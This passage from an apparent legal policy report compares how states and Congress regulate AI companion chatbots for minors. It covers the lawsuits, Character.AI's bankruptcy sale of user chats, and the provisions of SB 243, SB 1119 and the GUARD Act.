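None of these lawsuits is about Meta's chatbots, even though Meta's rules prompted the August letter. Meta did reach a $17 billion settlement with the states in August 2026, but the California lawsuit it would resolve concerned features of Instagram and Facebook that drive compulsive use. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says that 51 attorneys general took part and that a court still had to approve the deal. The settlement shows how much a large group of states can get from a company by suing it.

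### The companies' defenses

In public, the companies mostly point to changes they have already made. Character.AI responded to Kentucky's lawsuit by saying it had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chats for users under 18. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It released a version for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune noted that the states' allegations may all predate it. The timing might help OpenAI resist an order to change its product, but it would do little against penalties for past conduct. Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

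Free speech is a broader defense. If the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, a state cannot easily punish a company for them, and users may have their own right to receive them. Character.AI made this argument against Megan Garcia's lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was not prepared at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design.

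No appeals court reviewed that ruling before Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families. A state court in Kentucky or Arizona is free to disagree with it.

Section 230, a federal law, prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also overrides conflicting state laws, including criminal ones, so it would be a serious obstacle if it applied. But ChatGPT generates its own answers, which makes it difficult for OpenAI to call them someone else's information. Character.AI could make a better argument about characters that its users invented, although its model still generates what those characters say. The company did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, so her ruling does not decide whether the law applies.

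Both defenses are weakest against legal claims about a company's own marketing. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and Section 230 does not cover a company's statements about its own product. This is probably why the states focused so much on what OpenAI said about its testing.

### Character.AI in bankruptcy court

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Bankruptcy does not normally stop a state from pursuing a consumer protection case, but it makes collecting money much harder. Kentucky sued the founders personally, which may prove important because they did not file for bankruptcy with the company.

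Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes it as a reservation of rights, which left the states free to object to a sale. The attorneys general worried that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could remove them. The court then ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

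A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the opening bid of $10 million for the platform and its chat histories. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the bidder was formed a day before it made its offer and that the deal put no privacy limits on it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, secret until the judge insisted on a name. By then 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale.

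Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Character.AI said on 2 December that it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The timing suggests that the attorneys general's objection had an effect. The protection depends on how Character.AI determines users' ages, since a child who gave a false birth date could still count as an adult. The remaining users' chat histories would transfer with the platform. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

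## California's SB 243 and the federal GUARD Act compared

The attorneys general sued under consumer protection laws that mostly predate companion chatbots, while California wrote a new law specifically for these products. State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, partly in response to the death of Sewell Setzer, whose mother campaigned for the bill. That was seven months before Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules and set off Hawley's investigation. The legislature passed the bill on 11 September 2025, the day the FTC announced its orders.

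Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act six weeks after the Senate hearing. SB 243 is meant to make AI companions safer for minors, while the GUARD Act would bar minors from using them.

### What SB 243 requires

*Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), the enacted text of SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

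Under SB 243, an operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. It may not let the chatbot talk to anyone without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. It must publish details of the protocol online and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. It must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

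An operator that knows a user is a minor has further duties. It must disclose that the chatbot is AI, even if that is obvious. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, it must remind the minor to take a break and repeat that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

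From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and on how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from these reports. The number of referrals alone will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that a chatbot attracts many users in crisis or that its operator is good at noticing them.

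Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, attorney's fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. This private right of action matters a lot because the law assigns no agency to enforce it, although state prosecutors could probably use California's general law against unlawful business practices. SB 243 has no rule on arbitration, so a company might still try to keep a family out of court, as Jane Doe said Character.AI had done to hers.

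### Why both sides objected

TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained in 2025 that the bill would burden general-purpose AI models. They had reason to worry, because the bill's definition depends on what a chatbot can do for a lonely user, regardless of its intended purpose.

Child safety groups thought the final bill did too little. Earlier versions would have required independent audits, restricted rewards that keep people chatting, and given the periodic reminders to all users. After lawmakers removed these provisions and added exemptions, Common Sense Media withdrew its support. The group was also sponsoring a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit interactions.

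Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed the stricter AB 1064 because he feared that companies would respond to it by shutting minors out altogether. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), he promised to build on SB 243 the following year with a bill that let young people use AI safely.

### What the GUARD Act would do

The GUARD Act is intended to bring about the outcome that worried Newsom. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a rewritten version 22-0 on 30 April 2026, but some coverage of the vote described the original bill. K-12 Dive reported that all chatbot users would have to verify their age and that fines would reach $100,000. The approved text, printed with the original in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025), requires age checks only for AI companions and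 sets a maximum fine of $250,000.

The GUARD Act defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained personal relationship or emotional interaction with the user. The chatbot must also do at least one of the following: persistently show affection or attachment, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or maintain a lasting persona that presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

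On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze every companion account and reopen it only for users who had verified that they were adults. A typed birth date would not be enough. Companies could rely on government ID, on a bank, device or app store account whose age information came from verified ID, or on any other commercially reasonable method of determining whether someone is an adult. They would have to repeat the checks periodically.

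Other rules would apply to nearly all public chatbots, but not to narrow tools such as a bot that handles only one kind of query. Each chatbot would have to disclose at the start of every conversation that it is AI, and regularly tell users that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. It could not claim to be human or a licensed professional.

The criminal provisions cover anyone who offers a chatbot to the public while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. The penalty is a fine, with no prison term.

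Under the GUARD Act, the U.S. Attorney General could seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of the ban, the age checks or the disclosure rules. State attorneys general could also sue, but only for a court order. The Act gives the FTC no role and families no right to sue. Penalties would therefore depend on the Justice Department's priorities, whereas SB 243 relies on injured people finding lawyers to bring their cases.

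The GUARD Act has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May 2026, with no sign of a floor vote by early December. A companion bill is in the House. If neither passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a separate bill to create a federal program for assessing AI systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

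### Three test cases

| Case | SB 243 | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|
| A 16-year-old confides in a general assistant | May continue, with break reminders if the company knows the user's age | Loses access if the assistant counts as a companion |
| A minor talks to a role-play character | May continue, with the same protections | Loses access in most cases |
| The company does not know a user's age | Gets only the protections that adults get | Cannot use a companion without proving adulthood |

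SB 243 very probably covers assistants such as ChatGPT. Its exemption for productivity tools applies only to bots that people use solely for productivity, and many people use ChatGPT for comfort. Under the law, a 16-year-old could keep confiding in ChatGPT, but OpenAI would have to refer the teenager to a crisis service if the conversation turned to suicide.

It is unclear whether the GUARD Act's ban would apply in a case like Adam Raine's, because that depends on how the assistant replies. If it responds to a teenager's confidences in a way that simulates emotional interaction, it is a companion. The definition seems to apply to the whole chatbot, so the teenager might also lose its help with homework. If the assistant responds drily and suggests talking to an adult, it may fall outside the ban. OpenAI could also offer minors a separate version without the emotional features.

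A lot of money depends on how laws treat general assistants. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have been trying to get states to exempt some of their key products from chatbot rules.

A Character.AI persona that acts as a teenager's girlfriend fits the GUARD Act's definition of an AI companion almost perfectly, but the narrator of an adventure story might not if it never simulates a relationship with the player.

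SB 243's sexual content rule for minors covers sexually explicit images and statements directly urging a minor to engage in sexual conduct, so it would not clearly prohibit the "romantic or sensual" conversations that Meta's leaked standards allowed. The GUARD Act's criminal provisions might not cover many of those conversations either, because they require sexually explicit conduct or obscene material. The act would prevent such conversations mainly through its ban on AI companions for minors.

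SB 243 does not require companies to ask users their age. Its extra duties apply only if a company "knows" that a user is a minor, which gives companies an incentive not to find out. A company would still struggle to claim ignorance about a child who had first entered an under-13 birth date. The GUARD Act removes the incentive not to find out by locking out everyone whose age is unknown, including adults who would rather not show ID.

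Which approach is better depends largely on whether companies can make emotional chatbots safe for teenagers. The evidence from 2025 was not encouraging, since Meta AI did badly in Common Sense Media's tests. SB 243 requires a protocol but no independent test of whether it works. Character.AI chose to remove open-ended chats for users under 18, which makes a ban on that kind of product look less extreme. A ban that also covered general assistants would take much more away from teenagers, and some of them would probably move to obscure apps that ignore the law.

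### The objections to age verification

To keep minors out, a company has to check adults' ages too, so an adult who wants to talk to a companion about an illness or an affair would first have to identify themselves to the company or a verification firm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the GUARD Act partly for this reason. The Character.AI bankruptcy shows that the worry is reasonable, because a company that promises to protect intimate chats may later have to sell them.

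Age checks also raise a free speech problem. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), which analyzes a different child safety bill, explains that courts have found such checks can keep minors from lawful speech and burden adults. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites under intermediate scrutiny, a fairly forgiving test. Outside obscenity cases, some courts have applied strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored law.

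The GUARD Act's sponsors have answered objections mostly through the text of the bill. One finding states that protecting children from AI companions is "a compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use in strict scrutiny. The rewritten version no longer requires ID from users of non-companion chatbots. Companies could collect only the minimum data needed and could not keep it longer than necessary, sell it or share it. On the broader objection that the bill goes too far, Hawley told the committee that "no amount of profit" justified the damage to families, as Medill (2026) reported.

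These changes would help the bill in court, but they don't settle whether it would survive. Hawley's argument about profit is not a response to adults who simply want privacy, and the summary his office issued after the vote does not mention age verification. Opponents could also argue that if California can protect minors with crisis protocols and time limits, Congress doesn't need a ban, and a judge might ask the same question. The sponsors would have to show that those measures don't work, and the FTC's unpublished study might contain the best evidence on that.

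### Whether federal law would override California's

The GUARD Act would preserve the enforcement of any state law "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the Act itself. It is hard to say whether SB 243 meets that standard, because it is weaker than the Act on minors' access but stronger on suicide protocols and private lawsuits. Even if it fell short, the Act would override it only if the two laws conflicted, and a company could obey both by barring minors from its companions and keeping a suicide protocol for adults. SB 243's duties toward minors would then matter mainly for chatbots that meet California's definition but not the federal one.

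The House passed a milder bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The package requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. When a House committee advanced it in March, its chatbot section also included advice for children to take a break after three hours and a ban on chatbots posing as doctors or therapists, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). Those provisions look much like SB 243's. The federal bill is stronger in one respect, because according to the Congressional Research Service its chatbot duties apply if a company knew or should have known that the user was a minor, so deliberate ignorance would be a poor defense.

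Whether the KIDS Act threatens state law is disputed. The Congressional Research Service calls it a federal floor that would override only conflicting state laws and preserve those that give minors greater protection. But 44 attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. In Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell said the wording would have prevented landmark social media cases in California, and Representative Frank Pallone replied that it was written to protect stronger state laws. SB 243 looks fairly safe under this text, though a company would have a new argument to try in court.

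Another proposal could be a greater threat to SB 243. POLITICO reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn was working with the White House on a children's safety package that could block or replace some state AI laws. Its effect on California is unclear without a final text.

Several other Senate bills are closer to California's approach than to the GUARD Act. One from Adam Schiff and John Curtis would require design guardrails and parental settings (Senator Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). Another, from Senators Kim and Husted, would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act has passed committee, but EFF objects to it (Mullin, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model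 On Every Family*, 2026). Senators who want to regulate companions therefore disagree about whether to ban them for minors.

### The newer state laws

States have moved much faster. By November 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states that year. SB 243's three-hour interval has spread to Connecticut, Georgia and Washington, which require a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and every hour for minors, according to an August edition of the tracker by Gluck and Fryc (2026). Ambrose warns that a patchwork of state rules would complicate compliance. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes a possible consensus instead, because several of the new laws are similar. A large company could satisfy both intervals by issuing hourly reminders everywhere,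 so at least this part of the patchwork is manageable.

California has already rewritten part of its own law through SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Legislators built on the framework of a joint ballot measure on chatbots that Common Sense Media and OpenAI had dropped. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported the bill and praised its "continued access to useful AI tools". Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed an earlier version as too prescriptive.

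SB 1119 keeps SB 243's definition but changes the result in all three test cases. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the 16-year-old would be limited by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent could change those limits. The company would have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. Role-play characters could remain available to minors, but the company would also have to take reasonable measures to stop the characters from simulating romantic interest.

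A company that doesn't know a user's age must get an age signal from the device or app store, or else give everyone the child protections. This is much less intrusive than the GUARD Act's checks, but easier to evade if the device's age setting is based on what somebody typed in.

If a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the text lets the company notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, though Lecher describes alerts to parents as mandatory when a chatbot detects a threat. The company must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

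SB 1119 also requires risk assessments and independent audits, which were among the measures child safety groups had wanted in SB 243. Public prosecutors can enforce it, and children who suffer actual harm can sue.

Most of the new safeguards start on 1 July 2027. But SB 1119 deletes SB 243's extra duties toward known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, when most California laws signed in 2026 take effect. If so, neither law will require companies to give teenagers break reminders for the first six months of 2027. SB 243's suicide protocol and private right of action will remain in force.
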